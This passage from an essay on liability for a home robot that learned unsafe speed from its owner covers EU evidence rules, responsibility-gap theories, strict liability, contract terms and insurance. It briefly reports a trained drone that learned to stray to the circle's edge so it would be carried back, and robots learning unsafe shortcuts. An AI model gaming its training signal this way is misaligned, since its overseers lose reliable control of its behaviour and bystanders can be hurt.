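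Comparing a taught robot to a dog supports a duty on owners to supervise their robots, but it is a poor reason to excuse the manufacturer. Unlike a dog breeder, a manufacturer may be able to update 10,000 robots overnight. It may also know about near misses in other people's homes, so the first injury anywhere could put it on notice about every robot it has sold. Owners may get less warning than they would from a dog, because most people can recognize a nervous dog, but a robot that has learned to take unsafe shortcuts may look the same as before.

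### Who holds the record of what the owner taught

The boy's parents know that the robot was moving fast and that the tea was hot. To explain the accident, they may also need the factory speed, the owner's requests, the software version and the sensor readings from the few seconds before it. They have none of this information. The requests may be in the owner's app, the sensor readings in the robot, and the rest on the manufacturer's servers.

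Under Article 9 of the EU directive, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. The law firm Reed Smith describes this as a significant change for countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

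The parents still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but Article 10 lets a court presume some of this:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
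- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the parents show that what they allege is likely.

If the robot counts as machinery, the ban on hazardous changes during learning could be the most useful of these safety rules. Leaving out a legally required log also counts as a breach. If the parents have to rely on complexity, they can point to the preamble, which lists machine learning as a relevant factor, and they don't have to explain how the system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with data showing that the boy's older sister had knocked the cup over.

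The rules on evidence have serious gaps. Article 9 applies to the parties in the case, and the preamble leaves evidence held by anyone else to national law. If the parents sue only the manufacturer, they may have trouble getting the record on the owner's phone. The owner might also erase the robot's memory after the accident, perhaps just to stop it from hurrying.

The parents have three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Their right normally expires ten years after the robot reached the market. But the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety decisions for only one year. If a family spends 18 months on skin grafts before calling a lawyer, the company may have lawfully deleted the most important evidence. Manufacturers could prevent this by keeping records of trips that end in a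 collision or a spill for much longer than those of ordinary trips, which would also protect the household's privacy better than keeping everything.

This help does not extend to a claim against the owner. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence cases easier to prove, but withdrew it in early 2025, as Wolf Theiss notes. The boy would have to rely on ordinary national procedure to show what the owner knew.

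In the United States, each side can usually demand documents from the other and from third parties, and courts can penalize a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. Juries may sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, though this is easier when a product plainly malfunctions than when a robot does what it has learned to do. The family would probably have to pay an expert to examine the learning system.

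No court has applied the new EU directive to a learned preference, since it doesn't yet cover any product. The law firm Wolf Theiss expects useful decisions to take some time. They should be fairly easy to find, because EU countries will have to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database.

### Whether anyone is to blame

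The boy may be compensated even if no one did anything clearly wrong. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behavior and can control it. When a machine learns during use, its manufacturer and operator can no longer predict what it will do, so neither meets that condition. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

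His argument partly fits the drinks robot. The owner didn't know about the close passes, and no engineer predicted what would happen in this living room. But engineers can be to blame without predicting the exact accident. They could foresee that some owners would ask for speed and that some homes would have toddlers, and they decided whether to cap the robot's speed. Someone who knowingly sells an unpredictable machine without limits can be blamed for that choice. The argument for a gap is more convincing when the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution and the robot still hurt someone because of a lesson no one could have foreseen.

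Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided the problem into four gaps. In the boy's case, there may be nobody who deserves blame (a culpability gap) and nobody who can explain to his parents why the robot did it (a moral accountability gap). If a public care home ran the robot, officials might be unable to explain its behavior to citizens (a public accountability gap). Before the accident, nobody may have felt obliged to prevent it (an active responsibility gap). Compensation closes none of these gaps, though the threat of having to pay it could reduce the last. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) take up the four gaps in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, where they reject the idea of putting responsibility on the robot and instead discuss the duties of universities, companies and governments. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, is less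 worried, because he thinks our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with such machines.

### Immunity, strict liability and other remedies

Legal scholars have mostly asked who should pay. In *Open Robotics* (2011), Ryan Calo worried that fear of lawsuits might lead companies to sell only closed robots, which do one job, and abandon more useful open ones. An open robot has no fixed purpose, runs other people's software and is designed to be modified, so its maker could be sued over uses it never imagined. Calo proposed giving makers selective immunity for what users do with open robots, modeled on American laws that protect websites and gun manufacturers.

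This immunity makes some sense when a hobbyist writes a juggling program and the robot drops a knife. It makes much less sense for the drinks robot, whose owner used the manufacturer's teaching system as advertised. Immunity in that case would leave the boy with a claim only against the owner and remove much of the company's incentive to install a cap. F. Patrick Hubbard (2014), in *"Sophisticated Robots"*, argued more generally that existing liability law already balances safety and innovation reasonably well, and found proposals for fundamental change unpersuasive.

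David Vladeck (2014) took the opposite position in *Machines Without Principals*, which is mainly about driverless cars. If an autonomous machine injures someone and nobody can explain why, he would make the manufacturer, and possibly its parts suppliers, pay without proof of a defect. He argued that victims shouldn't bear such losses, that companies can spread the cost across all their customers, and that a predictable rule avoids expensive disputes over what went wrong. In the boy's case, this rule would matter most if he had run out from behind the sofa and the robot had no identifiable fault. However, customers would end up paying for some accidents that no reasonable design could have prevented.

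*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) examines what courts should order once they have found someone liable. It describes a drone that engineers trained to fly to the middle of a circle. When the drone strayed too far, someone switched it off and carried it back, so it learned to head for the edge to be returned to the circle. An owner's well-meant corrections can teach a robot the wrong behavior in the same way.

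Somebody also has to translate an order not to endanger children into distances, speeds and levels of certainty before a robot can follow it. Damages need no such translation, but a company may treat them as a business cost. In the example with 10,000 robots, the scalds cost $3 million. If only three victims in ten sue successfully, the company expects to pay $0.9 million. If slower service lowers the price it can charge by the value of its customers' lost time, the cap costs it about $1 million, so it saves money by leaving the cap out. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by 10/3, or a regulator could require the cap. Requiring the cap seems better for a danger this easy to foresee, because it protects the child before the first accident.

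### Terms of sale

Many manufacturers will try to settle liability in the contract. Their terms might make owners responsible for everything they teach the robot, limit damages to the purchase price or send all disputes to private arbitration. Under Article 15 of the EU directive, no such term can limit the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The preamble also rules out national caps on the amount of compensation.

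American law gives companies more freedom, but courts usually won't let a seller of new products use a disclaimer to avoid liability for physical injury. An arbitration clause might bind the owner but not a visiting child, who never agreed to it.

The most worrying term for owners is an *indemnity*, a promise to repay the manufacturer if someone else sues it. The boy would still receive his money, but the company could then bill the family. An EU court might strike out such a promise as an unfair consumer term, and an American court might refuse to enforce it, but an owner who received a demand for 300,000 might settle before a court ruled on the promise.

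### Insurance

Household insurance may already cover the owner if carelessness led to a guest's injury. Whether it covers a robot depends on the policy, and some insurers may never have considered the question. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (@Alvy, 2026) retells a talk by the historian Emily Kate Genatowski, who lived for a year with a Unitree G1 named Tova. The robot could detect obstacles but gestured clumsily, and it broke cups, vases and all her wine glasses. When she tried to add it to her insurance, the insurer thought the call was a joke. The article's summary says that no company would insure the robot, but the story mentions only one insurer's reaction, so it is better evidence that insurers were unprepared than that home robots cannot be insured.

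Insurers have reason to hesitate, because they have almost no claims to learn from. If two scalds a year among 10,000 robots cost $300,000 each, the average cost is $60 per robot. But an insurer that had watched only 300 robots for a year, without a single claim, could be 95% confident only that the yearly rate was below about 1 in 100. At that rate, the average cost would be $3,000 per robot, so a careful insurer might charge far more than $60 or refuse coverage. Past claims would also be less useful for predicting future ones if the robot's behavior kept changing, so insurers might want to know its speed cap and what feedback can alter.

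Manufacturers may also find it harder to get insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies. If a robot plans its movements with a language model, an insurer could argue that such an exclusion applies.

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution called for compulsory insurance for some robots. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 shows how this could work. When a self-driving car injures someone, the insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under a similar rule for home robots, the insurer could pay the boy's parents while it argued with the manufacturer over who had taught the robot to hurry. Compulsory insurance would be excessive for a robot vacuum, but it is a fairly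 modest requirement for a 60-kilogram machine that carries boiling water past guests.
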